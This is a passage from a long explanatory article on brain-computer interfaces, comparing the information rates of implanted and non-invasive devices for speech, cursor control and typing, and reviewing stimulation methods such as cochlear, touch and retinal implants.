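In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues described a different method they tried with T15's implant. Their decoder turned neural activity directly into sound, without first decoding words. The delay was only about 25 milliseconds, so T15 heard his synthetic voice as he tried to speak. He could stress a word, raise his pitch to ask a question and sing short melodies. But listeners who wrote down what they heard got somewhat under 60% of the words right, because there was no language model to correct slurred syllables. For now, users have to choose between accurate text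 that arrives late and an expressive voice that is hard to understand.

All these systems require the user to attempt to speak, which can be tiring. Decoding inner speech, the silent voice in which people talk to themselves, would avoid that. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues asked four people with paralysis to imagine saying sentences without trying to move. The motor cortex produced patterns much like those of attempted speech, but weaker. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the decoder got up to about 74% of the words right.

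The team also picked up traces of inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce, such as numbers they counted in their heads. To protect private thoughts, the team trained one decoder to ignore inner speech and made another start only when the user thought of an unusual password.

Decoding inner speech is the closest implants have come to reading thought directly, but so far it gives little support to the idea that people think faster than their bodies can express. Participants imagined ordinary sentences one word at a time, and the decoder made more mistakes than it did with attempted speech. The main advantages of inner speech so far are comfort and silence, since no one has shown that a person can use it to send correct, intended sentences faster than another person can say them.

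### Why cursor scores are hard to compare

Card and colleagues found that T15's electrodes, which sit in the speech area, also picked up signals for moving a cursor. T15 began by imagining his hand on a mouse, but over time he stopped thinking about the hand and moved the cursor by what he called "intuition". He scored 2.9 bits per second on a 14-by-14 grid.

The usual score for such tasks is the information transfer rate, which is the bits per choice, given by Wolpaw's formula, multiplied by the choices per second. With 196 squares and no mistakes, each click conveys log₂ 196, or 7.6 bits. If one click in ten is wrong, this drops to 6.4 bits. T15's 2.9 bits per second is therefore equivalent to about one correct click every two and a half seconds.

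The choice of grid can change which device looks better. Card and colleagues had T15 repeat the test with an eye tracker, which moves the pointer to where the user looks. They also tried a coarser 6-by-6 grid covering about the same area.

| | Implant | Eye tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 grid | 2.90 bits per second | 0.80 bits per second |
| 6 × 6 grid | 1.67 bits per second | 2.59 bits per second |

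The implant was more than three times as fast as the eye tracker with small squares, but a third slower with large ones. The eye tracker can't aim precisely, so it scores poorly on small targets, but it is fast on large ones. The implant took roughly three seconds per click on either grid, and its score fell with large squares mainly because a click on one of 36 squares conveys only 5.2 bits. Tests with the same man could therefore favor either device, depending on the size of the squares.

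This problem affects scores from different laboratories. In a 2017 Stanford study cited in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, three people with earlier implants scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Noland Arbaugh's best score with the Neuralink implant later rose from 8.0 to 9.51, with only about 15% of the electrodes active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* By January 2026, several participants had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that Neuralink gives for able-bodied people using a mouse. The Neuralink figures come from the company, and *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* (2026) notes that most of what is known about its implant comes from trial registrations and blog posts instead of peer-reviewed reports. Still, the progress since 2017 is too large for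 the choice of grid to explain.

Even the mouse has no single score. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, measured 48 people without disabilities and got 5.2 bits per second when the targets formed a ring, and 6.0 when there were just two, side by side. They used Fitts' law, a standard way of scoring pointing devices, which defines the difficulty of a movement as

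log₂ (*d*/*w* + 1) bits

where *d* is the distance to the target and *w* its width. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives the rate, after an adjustment to the width for how widely the clicks scatter.

Suppose someone takes one second to click the correct square on a 32-by-32 grid, and the target is ten squares away. The grid score is 10 bits, because the person could have chosen any of 1,024 squares. Fitts' law gives 3.5 bits (log₂ 11) for the same click, because it uses only the target's distance and size. Both measures are valid, but they are not directly comparable, so an implant's 10 bits per second on a grid is not twice as good as a mouse's 5 under Fitts' law.

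Cursor scores are even less comparable with rates of speech. A person clicking one key a second on an on-screen keyboard would write 12 words a minute, or 1 bit per second of English. The same pace on a grid of 1,024 squares would score 10 bits per second. Bigger keys would allow faster clicks, but T15's 4.7 bits per second of speech is still far more useful for writing than a cursor score of 10. A cursor is much better for choosing a point in a drawing.

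In 2024 Elon Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expected Neuralink's scores to reach 100 bits per second and then 1,000, and that in five years "we might be at a megabit" (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). Two years later, the company's reported scores are a little above 10 bits per second. Cursor control could hardly raise them much further, because on a grid of 1,024 squares, 100 bits per second would require ten correct clicks every second, and a megabit would require 100,000. Reaching such rates would require a kind of output that no one has yet demonstrated in a person.

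### Two hundred bits per second, in sheep

The Paradromics result of over 200 bits per second measures how much information the tones decoded from sheep's auditory cortex, the part of the brain that responds to sound, gave about the tones actually played. It doesn't measure how well an implant reads intent, because the sheep made no choices and sent no messages. Their brains responded to the sounds whether or not they paid attention.

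One Paradromics demonstration shows text appearing as fast as a skilled reader can read, beside the slower text of rival implants. This comparison can easily mislead. Paradromics explains that its researchers took a written transcript, gave each character its own sequence of five tones, played the tones to the sheep, and turned the decoded tones back into characters. The sheep's hearing only carried text that already existed, while the rival rates come from people selecting letters themselves.

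The benchmark is useful as a test of hardware. The team took its measurements more than ten months after surgery, so the implant had kept working well. They also found that cutting the delay from 56 milliseconds to 11 roughly halved the rate. A decoder that waits longer has more signal to work with, so it can achieve a better rate, but with more lag. The company gives the example of a video game, which becomes clumsy at a delay of 200 milliseconds and unplayable at 500. T15's text decoder, whose final pass takes nearly two seconds, would be much too slow for the game, though it works well for writing.

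The demonstration also shows that spare capacity can be used to reduce errors. The researchers used five tones per character, far more than the minimum, and accepted a lower speed in return for almost no errors. A person with such an implant might use the extra capacity to get a more accurate speech decoder, a clearer instant voice or finer control of a robotic hand. That depends on whether the motor cortex of someone trying to speak yields as much information as the auditory cortex of a sheep hearing clean, separate tones, which the benchmark can't show. If it does, the sensor could carry about fifteen times the 13 bits per second of ordinary speech, though the person would still have to decide what to say.

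### The state of the trials

All this evidence comes from a small number of people. Dohle and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2024 for people with implants that decode intended movement or speech. They found 57 in published studies and another 23 through company announcements, conference talks and correspondence, for a total of 80 worldwide. No such implant had approval for ordinary clinical use when their review appeared in July 2025.

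Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. One, a 23-year-old medical student, uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day to study. In Britain, the company's implant is being tested in GB-PRIME, an early feasibility study, which mainly tests whether a device is safe and works at all. The study's first patient moved a computer cursor within hours of surgery, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

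LINK, the pivotal trial that American regulators allowed in November 2026, has to meet a higher standard. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) describes it as a trial for people with ALS. According to Silverman, Neuralink did not announce how many people will take part, how long the trial will run or when it might finish. Paradromics is at an earlier stage, and the first implant in its own trial took place in Michigan in June 2026. China has gone further in one respect by approving its first brain-computer interface for commercial use. Paradromics' *Give 'Em Something to Talk About* discusses that approval for American investors and policymakers.

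Regulators will not approve a medical device on bits per second alone. Of the 112 studies that Dohle and colleagues reviewed, most reported how well the decoder or the user did on a task, and only 18% measured a clinical outcome, such as hand function, independence in daily life or quality of life. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure clinical outcomes, as the US Food and Drug Administration has pointed out. T15's 3,800 hours of use and his full-time job are unusually strong evidence of benefit, but they come from one man, and larger trials will need a way to measure such outcomes across many participants.

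## What is lost when the sensors stay outside the brain?

T15 and Noland Arbaugh both needed brain surgery, and few healthy people would accept that to type a little faster. A device outside the head avoids the operation, but its sensors receive a weaker and blurrier signal. The loss depends on where the sensors sit and whether they detect electrical activity, magnetic fields or blood flow.

### Reading commands at the wrist

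The easiest way to read the brain's commands without opening the skull is to record them at the muscles. When a person moves a finger, a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires and triggers a whole group of muscle fibres. The fibres amplify the signal enough for electrodes on the skin to detect single commands lasting a few thousandths of a second.

*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a Meta wristband that reads muscle signals through 16 channels. Its decoder worked on new users without any of their data because it was trained on as many as 6,527 other people, whereas most decoders have to learn each user's signals from scratch. New users held their fingers as if around a pen and wrote at 20.9 words a minute. Training on 20 minutes of a person's own data improved the decoder's typical performance by 16%.

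Ordinary devices were still faster in every comparison. Moving a cursor onto a target took 1.51 seconds with the wristband and 0.68 with a trackpad. Users made 0.88 gestures a second with the wristband, compared with 1.45 commands a second with a game controller. A phone keyboard allows about 36 words a minute. Kaifosh and Reardon put the wristband's handwriting rate at 528 bits a minute, or 8.8 bits per second, but the rate is only 1.7 bits per second if each character counts as 1 bit.

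Strictly speaking, the wristband is not a brain-machine link, because the user has to move, even if only slightly. It can't pick up a thought that never becomes a command to the hand. Its advantage is convenience, since someone wearing smart glasses could write on the move without holding anything.

### Why the skull blurs the signal

An EEG cap measures voltages on the scalp. It can follow changes within milliseconds but can't tell apart sources that lie close together. Spikes hardly reach it, because they are so brief that those of neighbouring neurons seldom coincide, and their voltages mostly cancel. The cap detects slower currents, which flow when neurons receive signals and add up when many thousands of cells lying in parallel are active at the same time.

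Bone conducts electricity poorly, so these currents spread sideways before they cross the skull, and each electrode ends up with a mixture from several centimetres of cortex. Distance would blur the signal even without bone. Imagine the activity of the cortex as alternating positive and negative stripes. Close up, a sensor can tell one stripe from the next, but farther away it receives both and they cancel. For a flat surface and uniform tissue, a pattern that repeats every *λ* millimetres shrinks at distance *d* by the factor

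e^(−2π*d*/*λ*)

The scalp is roughly 15 millimetres from the cortex. At that distance, a pattern of electrical activity that repeats every 60 millimetres keeps about a fifth of its strength. One that repeats every 10 millimetres keeps less than a ten-thousandth, which is lost in the noise, and one that repeats every millimetre keeps about 10⁻⁴¹. Aleph's post *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) therefore argues that even millions of sensors would not make EEG sharp. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing a rival method, but the physics supports it.

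Better software can't restore the missing detail either. Let *X* be what the person intends, *Y* the recording and *Z* the decoder's output. Because the decoder has only the recording to work from, the information that its output carries about the intention can't exceed what the recording carries:

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

Decoders have improved greatly because early ones left much of the information in *Y* unused. A language model can fill gaps, as T15's does, but it adds no information to *Y*.

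### Spelling with an EEG cap

The classic EEG speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns in turn, eight flashes a second. About 300 milliseconds after the character the user wants flashes, a small wave called the P300 appears in the EEG. A single wave is hard to distinguish from noise, so the speller repeats the flashes until it can reliably identify the character.

In *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 78 volunteers to simulate each of them spelling out the American Declaration of Independence. Conventional flashing gave 52 bits a minute. Adding a language model to suggest words raised this to about 75, and a model with 70 billion parameters did no better than GPT-2, which dates from 2019. A simulated perfect model, which always predicted the next word correctly,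 reached 78 bits a minute, or 1.3 per second.

The remaining limit is noise in the brain signal, which makes the speller repeat the flashes. If one round of 12 flashes were enough to identify a character, the speller would convey log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits, every 1.5 seconds, which is 207 bits a minute. The simulation left out the computing time that a live system would need.

Flicker spellers are faster. *A 40-Class SSVEP Speller Dataset* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2025) describes one, tested on 40 people, with 40 keys that each flicker at a different rate between 14.0 and 21.8 times a second. The visual cortex follows the rate of the key the user looks at, and software searches for that rate in the EEG. Long sessions tire the eyes, which also weakens the signal. By 2021 the fastest flicker spellers had reached 60 characters a minute, according to Physics World. That is 12 words a minute, or 1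 bit per second of English. But a flicker speller mainly detects where the user is looking, which a camera can do without a cap.

In *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had volunteers draw by looking at flickering discs. Every four seconds, the volunteers looked at whichever of ten discs best overlapped the shape they had in mind. A choice among ten carries at most 3.3 bits, so the choices alone could carry at most 0.83 bits per second. The team reported 1.31 bits per second when software chose where to put the discs, and 4.21 when it built the picture from pieces of handwritten digits. They attribute the increase to information that the software added, so the 4.21 figure describes the person and the software together. They also accept that an eye tracker might give similar results.

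Controlling a cursor is harder still. Pino and colleagues had 48 people use both a commercial headband and a mouse. The headband reached 0.35 to 0.43 bits per second, against 5.2 to 6.0 for the mouse, even though it relied mostly on muscles and eye movements, with users tensing their jaws to click. Of the earlier EEG systems they list, one that used flicker reached 0.82 bits per second, and the others stayed below 0.2.

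### Typing inside a magnetic scanner

The currents that EEG detects also produce magnetic fields, which magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures with millisecond timing. Unlike EEG signals, these fields pass through the skull almost undistorted, but they still blur with distance. They are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's magnetic field, so the sensors have to work in a shielded room, and most need cooling with liquid helium.

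In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2025) compared MEG and EEG on the same task. Thirty-five healthy volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the result. A neural network called Brain2Qwerty estimated each key from half a second of signal around the keystroke, and a simple language model corrected the text. The system got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Individual error rates with MEG ranged from 19% to 45%.

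When Brain2Qwerty got a key wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring one, which suggests that it was decoding finger movements more than language. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested whether its accuracy came from the rhythm of the typing by replacing the recordings with artificial signals that kept the timing but contained no brain activity. Accuracy, with rare letters counted as heavily as common ones, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the 3.45% expected by chance, so most of it depended on the brain signals. Some decoders of single words had gained accuracy from this kind of timing shortcut.

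For the second version, described in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. This version no longer requires the timing of each keystroke. It gets 39% of words wrong on average, and 22% for the best participant. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that a large language model did much to lower word errors, from 55% to 39%, but raised character errors from 28% to 31%. This version's mistakes, like those of T15's decoder, are in fluent English, even when the whole sentence is wrong. When one participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the decoder produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

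Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rises by about the same amount each time the quantity of data doubles. Increasing the ten hours per person to 20 would therefore bring one such gain, and the next would require 40. The researchers saw no ceiling yet, but the information that reaches the sensors ultimately limits accuracy. The Decoder also reports that half the sensors worked nearly as well as all of them. This is good news for portable scanners, and it resembles how the gains from extra EEG sensors level off.

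Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls the system capable of real-time decoding, but The Decoder reports that it can't yet do this, and The Next Web (2026) reports that it produces text only after the user has finished typing. According to *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which sets standard tests for decoding speech from MEG, there is no clear path from decoding real typing to helping people who can't move their fingers. Healthy users have already entered the sentence into the computer by the time the scanner has recorded their brain activity.

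Decoding language without finger movements is much harder. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* pooled EEG and MEG from 723 people who were reading or listening. Given a list of 250 words, the decoder put the right one among its top ten guesses up to 37% of the time, against 4% by chance. Phonemes and single words are hard to recover from weak signals, so Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *The Semantic Bottleneck*, aim to decode the meaning of a whole sentence, which changes more slowly and involves wider areas of the brain. That may be enough to convey a general idea, but not text that must be exact, such as a password or a line of code.

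### Waiting for the blood

Active neurons use more energy, and nearby blood vessels widen to supply them. A scanner can therefore find active neurons by measuring changes in blood flow, which avoids the electrical blurring but adds a delay. The vessels take a second or more to respond, long after the spikes are over, and everything the neurons did in the meantime merges into a single slow rise in blood flow.

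A slow sensor can still convey a lot if each image contains enough information. Suppose it produces one independent image every two seconds. To match the 13 bits per second of speech, each image would have to convey 26 bits, so the decoder would have to distinguish 2²⁶, or about 67 million, states of mind. To reach 5 bits per second, it would have to distinguish about a thousand.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) gives the most detailed pictures of this kind without surgery. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It* describes a system that writes sentences about scenes people see or imagine. Unlike with a keyboard, the person doesn't have to find the words, but they do have to lie in a hospital scanner. Near-infrared devices are more portable. Their light passes through the skull, and blood absorbs it differently depending on how much oxygen the blood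 carries. However, tissue scatters the light, which blurs the image over a centimetre or more, and the light reaches only the outer cortex. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) cites work in which packing the lights and detectors more densely improved decoding, but nobody has shown a practical writing speed with near-infrared light.

Ultrasound offers much finer detail. The device sends sound into the brain and measures the echoes from moving blood. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) reports a resolution of about 0.1 millimetres and a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, although the lag in blood flow limits the effective timing to one or two seconds. Researchers have used ultrasound to decode which way a monkey was about to move, after removing part of its skull.

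The skull is the main obstacle. Sound travels through tissue at about 1,540 metres per second, so a wavelength of 0.1 millimetres requires a frequency of around 15 million cycles a second. Bone absorbs most sound at that frequency. At one million cycles a second, more sound gets through, but the wavelength is about 1.5 millimetres and the uneven bone still distorts the wave.

In June 2026 Aleph published a very detailed 3D image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Its researchers injected tiny gas bubbles, which reflect sound strongly, and over four minutes located the centre of each bubble as it drifted past. The image maps the vessels but doesn't show what the brain was doing. Imaging activity without bubbles means detecting the much fainter echoes of red blood cells. Aleph hopes machine learning will help, because standard processing keeps only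 0.1% of the data that a probe receives. This is reasonable, since the discarded data did reach the sensor. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million from investors in October for a surgery-free ultrasound interface.

### Merge Labs and its molecules

Merge Labs hopes to detect neural activity with ultrasound without waiting for blood flow to change. Neurons would produce proteins that alter the echo when the cells are active. In a statement reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, the company says that bandwidth and coverage of the brain must grow by "several orders of magnitude".

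Merge hasn't said which proteins it will use, but the best-known candidates come from the Caltech laboratory of Mikhail Shapiro, one of Merge's founders. Some microbes float by building gas vesicles, which are protein shells full of air. Air reflects sound strongly, so a cell with these shells stands out in an ultrasound image. A virus altered so that it can't reproduce can carry the genes for the shells into an animal's cells, which then build the shells.

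Several parts of this work in animals. A Caltech thesis by Shivaei describes ultrasound images of mammalian tissue in which a virus had delivered the gas-vesicle genes to cells. Another, *Acoustically Targeted Gene Delivery for Non-Invasive Neuroengineering*, describes using focused ultrasound to briefly loosen the walls of the brain's blood vessels, which normally keep viruses out, at a chosen spot. In rodents, improved viruses then delivered genes efficiently to neurons there, and fewer genes ended up in the rest of the body. The project went on to screen viruses in primates and to combine the method with gas vesicles.

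Most of these images show whether a cell has switched a gene on, and gene expression changes over hours or days. Reading intentions would require an echo that changes within a fraction of a second of a neuron firing, and then changes back. Calcium flows into neurons when they fire, and in 2023 Shapiro's group described a gas vesicle that responds to calcium. They showed it detecting the effect of a drug in living animals, which is far less demanding than tracking thoughts as they occur.

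If such a reporter were fast enough, the speed of sound would not be a serious obstacle. An echo from 10 centimetres down returns in about 0.13 milliseconds, so a probe could send more than 7,000 pulses a second. The images would still not resolve single neurons. Sumner Norman told Core Memory that ultrasound can resolve detail down to a hundred microns (0.1 millimetres). A cube of cortex that size holds a few dozen neurons, so each point in the image would blend their activity. But ultrasound could cover much of the brain at once, while an electrode picks up only the cells beside it.

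SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) quotes Merge as saying it will "avoid implants into brain tissue", but this doesn't rule out surgery. Core Memory reports that the first device might sit on the dura, the membrane between the skull and the brain, and that an external version might come later. Placing it on the dura would require opening the skull. Moving it outside would bring back the loss of detail through bone, as R&D World points out.

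Even with an external device, the method would alter cells inside the brain, possibly for life, so it would not be plainly non-invasive. The user could not remove the new genes. The virus might provoke the immune system or reach the wrong cells, and the neurons would have to keep making a foreign protein without harm. According to Core Memory, no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and an adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an unofficial listing, describes the project as pre-clinical, with no published human data. Merge has a plausible way around the limits of both electrodes and blood-flow measurement, but no one has publicly demonstrated the most important part, a fast reporter that works in a living brain.

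### Electrodes in a vein and on the cortex

Electrodes can get under the skull without entering the brain. Synchron's implant is a metal mesh tube with 16 electrodes. A doctor threads it through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex, where it springs open against the wall. It follows electrical changes within milliseconds, but the vein wall keeps it away from individual neurons, and it can go only where a vein is wide enough. In Synchron's first trial, two people with ALS typed about 14 and 20 characters a minute, the faster rate being about 4 words a minute. They used the implant only to click, and moved the cursor with an eye tracker.

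Surface implants lose far less than scalp sensors. By the formula above, a pattern that repeats every 10 millimetres keeps about half its strength one millimetre from the active cells, but less than a ten-thousandth at the scalp. A pattern that repeats every millimetre still weakens about 500-fold before it reaches a surface implant, so surface electrodes can distinguish small patches of cortex but not single neurons.

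This is enough to decode speech. In 2021 a surface implant with a 50-word vocabulary got 25.6% of words wrong, according to *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria*. Lévy and colleagues cite a 2023 result, also from a surface implant, of 79 words a minute with 15.2% of characters wrong on a test set of 372 different words. T15, whose electrodes were inside the cortex, reached 56 words a minute, but with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and far fewer errors. These results show that a link can reach useful speeds without detecting single spikes, but not that either kind of electrode is faster, because the two users had different illnesses and speed depends on how fast a person can attempt to speak.

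Precision Neuroscience is trying to make surface implants easier to insert. Its flexible film carries 1,024 electrodes, and a surgeon can slide it onto the cortex through a narrow slit in the skull. American regulators cleared it in 2025 for up to 30 days of use, which suits monitoring during brain surgery but not everyday computing.

### Sending signals in through the skull

Stimulation from outside faces similar barriers. A pair of scalp electrodes usually delivers one or two milliamps, and much of it runs through the skin between them. The field that reaches the cortex is generally below one volt per metre, which shifts a neuron's voltage by a few tenths of a millivolt at most. A resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire. The current can nudge neurons already close to firing but can't impose a pattern of spikes.

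A magnetic coil held against the head can make neurons fire, because its pulse passes through bone and drives a current in the tissue below. But the current is always strongest near the surface, so no arrangement of coils can focus it on a deep target and spare the cortex above. Even at the surface, a pulse affects an area a centimetre or more across.

Ultrasound can be focused deep in the brain. At 500 kilohertz, a frequency that gets through bone fairly well, the wavelength is 3 millimetres, and the focus is typically about that wide and several times as long. A focus 3 millimetres wide and 15 millimetres long has a volume of about 70 cubic millimetres, which in the cortex would contain more than a million neurons. Higher frequencies give a tighter focus, but the skull absorbs more of the sound and heats up.

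Sonogenetics is meant to make ultrasound more selective by giving chosen neurons a protein that responds to it. Researchers at the Salk Institute first used it to activate neurons in a worm (Salk Institute, 2026). Several groups have since done the same with mammalian cells, and the Salk researchers are now working towards treatments for conditions such as nerve damage outside the brain. The synthetic biologist Logan Thrasher Collins told Neurotech Reports that most light-sensitive proteins respond faster than the sound-sensitive ones. Sonogenetics can target a type of cell within the ultrasound's focus, but all the cells there with the protein receive the same pulse, so it can't send each one a separate signal. It also needs gene delivery, which carries the same risks as it does for Merge's reporters.

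### Compared with a keyboard and a voice

The table compares each method with what a healthy person can already do. The speeds come from different tests, and several of the slower methods produced far more errors than typing on a keyboard would.

| Method | Detail in space | Detail in time | Best output so far | What the user must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | – | – | 160 words a minute | Being overheard |
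| Keyboard, average typist | – | – | 51 words a minute | Busy hands |
| Muscle wristband | Single nerve commands | Milliseconds | 20.9 words a minute | A wristband |
| EEG | Centimetres | Milliseconds | 12 words a minute | A cap and flickering keys |
| MEG | About a centimetre | Milliseconds | 61% of words right, after typing | A shielded room |
| Near-infrared light | A centimetre or more | Seconds | No practical writing speed | A cap |
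| Ultrasound of blood flow | 0.1 mm with the skull open | 1–2 seconds | Direction of planned movements, in monkeys | An opening in the skull, for now |
| Merge Labs' reporters | 0.1 mm (goal) | Unknown | No published human data | New genes, and surgery at first |
| Electrodes in a vein | Millimetres or more | Milliseconds | 4 words a minute, with an eye tracker | An implant in a vein |
| Surface implant | About a millimetre | Milliseconds | 79 words a minute | Surgery through the skull |

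Only the surface implant produces text faster than an average typist, and it is still about half as fast as talking. Among the devices that need no surgery, the wristband comes closest to the speed of a keyboard, and it does so by taking its signal from the wrist rather than the brain. A healthy person who wants to send words or move a cursor currently has no good reason to use a device that reads the brain from outside.

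A signal blurred by the skull may be better suited to estimating a person's mental state than to carrying commands. Wang and colleagues distinguish devices that take commands from passive ones, which estimate how tired or overloaded a person is from brain activity the person isn't trying to control. A keyboard measures fatigue and overload only indirectly. An estimate that changes every few minutes needs very few bits, so a sensor cap could in principle supply it despite the blurring. It would be harder to show that the estimate is reliable and that acting on it helps the person think.

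## How much information can be written into the brain?

A beam of ultrasound focused through the skull reaches more than a million neurons at once. An implanted electrode reaches far fewer because it sits beside the cells it stimulates and needs only a tiny current, but it still can't target just one neuron.

### How an electrode makes neurons fire

The inside of a resting neuron is negative compared with the fluid around it. A short negative pulse from a nearby electrode lowers the voltage of the fluid, which shrinks the voltage difference across the cell's membrane. If the difference shrinks enough, the neuron fires. The electrode then delivers an equal positive pulse to cancel the charge from the first, since leftover charge would damage the tissue and the metal.

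Brain tissue conducts in every direction, so the current spreads to all the cells nearby. As a rule of thumb, the current needed to fire a neuron grows with the square of its distance from the electrode:

*I* = *K* × *r*²

*K* is typically about 1,300 microamps per square millimetre, though it varies more than tenfold from cell to cell. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, needed 67 microamps on average to make a blind woman see a point of light. At that current,

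*r* = √(67 ÷ 1,300) ≈ 0.23 millimetres

A sphere of that radius holds roughly a thousand cortical neurons. The pulse acts most easily on the long output fibres passing through it, so some neurons inside the sphere stay silent and some outside it fire. Surface electrodes are much less precise. They need milliamp currents and affect about a cubic centimetre of cortex, according to Fernández, Alfaro and González-López (2020), in *Toward Long-Term Communication With the Brain in the Blind by Intracortical Stimulation*.

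A thousand neighbouring neurons firing together is an odd signal for the brain. In the visual cortex, adjacent neurons respond to different things, such as edges at different angles, so a real scene excites some of them and leaves others quiet. The brain can interpret the artificial signal only if the cells have something in common, such as the same position on a map of the body or the visual field. Even then, making neurons fire doesn't guarantee a sensation. When Fernández and colleagues recorded from the woman's cortex during stimulation, she saw nothing in about a quarter of the trials in which activity rose.

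### Hearing with 22 electrodes

The cochlear implant is the most successful device for writing information into the nervous system, although its electrodes lie in the inner ear and stimulate the hearing nerve instead of the brain. Most models have 12 to 22 electrodes, while a healthy hearing nerve has about 30,000 fibres. The cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, is laid out by pitch, with high notes at one end and low notes at the other. A processor splits incoming sound into bands of pitch and sends each band to the electrode at the matching place, with stronger pulses for louder bands.

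Current from a cochlear implant spreads through the fluid of the inner ear, so users seldom benefit from more than about eight separate channels. Many can still follow a conversation in a quiet room without lip-reading, because speech remains intelligible when much of its detail is lost. People with normal hearing understand most sentences even after a computer has reduced them to four bands of noise. Music and conversation in crowded rooms are much harder to follow because they require finer distinctions of pitch.

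Someone who follows ordinary speech through a cochlear implant takes in about 13 bits per second, by the measure used for speech earlier. This is probably the highest rate at which any implant has delivered usable information.

How well the electrodes line up with the map of pitch matters at least as much as how many there are. For people with no working hearing nerve, surgeons place a similar number of electrodes on the brainstem, where the nerve would normally deliver its signals. The processor does much the same job, but most users get only a sense of sound and some help with lip-reading. This is partly because the brainstem's map of pitch runs inward from the surface, while the electrodes lie only on the surface.

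### Touch

A strip of cortex next to the motor cortex processes touch and contains a map of the body. Stimulating the part that represents the hand produces a feeling that seems to come from the hand, even in someone whose spinal injury has cut off sensation from the hand.

Researchers in Pittsburgh used this stimulation to give a paralysed man feedback from a robotic arm, which he controlled through electrodes in his motor cortex. Another 64 electrodes stimulated the touch area. When the robot's fingers pressed on an object, he felt pressure in his own fingers, and a firmer grip produced a stronger sensation. He had already practised with the arm for about two years, guided by sight alone. With touch added, his typical time to pick up an object and place it on a platform fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. He saved most of this time while grasping, because he no longer had to judge by eye whether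 he had hold of the object. Without the stimulation, his scores returned to their old level.

This is strong evidence that information written into the brain can be useful, though it comes from one man. Very little information was enough to halve his time. The stimulation conveyed roughly which fingers had made contact and how hard they were pressing, but it came at the right moment and in a form he didn't have to learn. The researchers thought a buzzer or a tone would have required learning, but they didn't test one.

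Later experiments produced richer sensations. In *Tactile Edges and Motion via Patterned Microstimulation of the Human Cortex*, Valle, Alamari and colleagues mapped where on the hand two paralysed people felt each electrode's stimulation, then stimulated several electrodes whose sensations lay in a row. Without being told what to expect, both participants reported feeling an edge. One of them identified which of five shapes he was feeling 82% of the time, or about 1.3 bits per shape by Wolpaw's formula. Stimulating the electrodes one after another felt like something moving across the skin, and the participants identified its direction 76% and 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

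Artificial touch often feels strange, so researchers have tried to improve it with biomimetic stimulation, which uses pulses whose strength varies as real neural activity does. In *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation*, three people compared these pulses with a real poke on a part of the hand that still had feeling. On 32% of the electrodes, a simple biomimetic pattern felt more like the poke than ordinary stimulation did. On the rest, it did not, perhaps because a thousand neurons still fired at the same time.

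Another approach is to let users search for the right stimulation pattern themselves. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, three paralysed men adjusted their own stimulation until it suited virtual objects they saw on a screen. Later, without seeing the objects, they matched the sensations to them more often than chance, but confused objects that would feel alike.

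The sensations can also last for years. In *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*, Greenspon, Hobbs and colleagues followed five people for two to ten years, delivering more than 168 million pulses. On average, 64% of the electrodes still reliably produced sensations of touch, and the stimulation caused no serious harm.

### Implants in the eye

Vision is harder, because a useful picture needs many more channels than a sentence does. The best results so far come from implants in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In some kinds of blindness the light receptors die but the cells behind them survive, so an implant can stimulate those cells and let the rest of the retina process the signal as usual.

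*Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* describes an early chip with 1,500 light sensors, each with its own electrode. Three blind volunteers could find bright objects on a dark table. One could also name a fork or a knife and read whole words in large letters.

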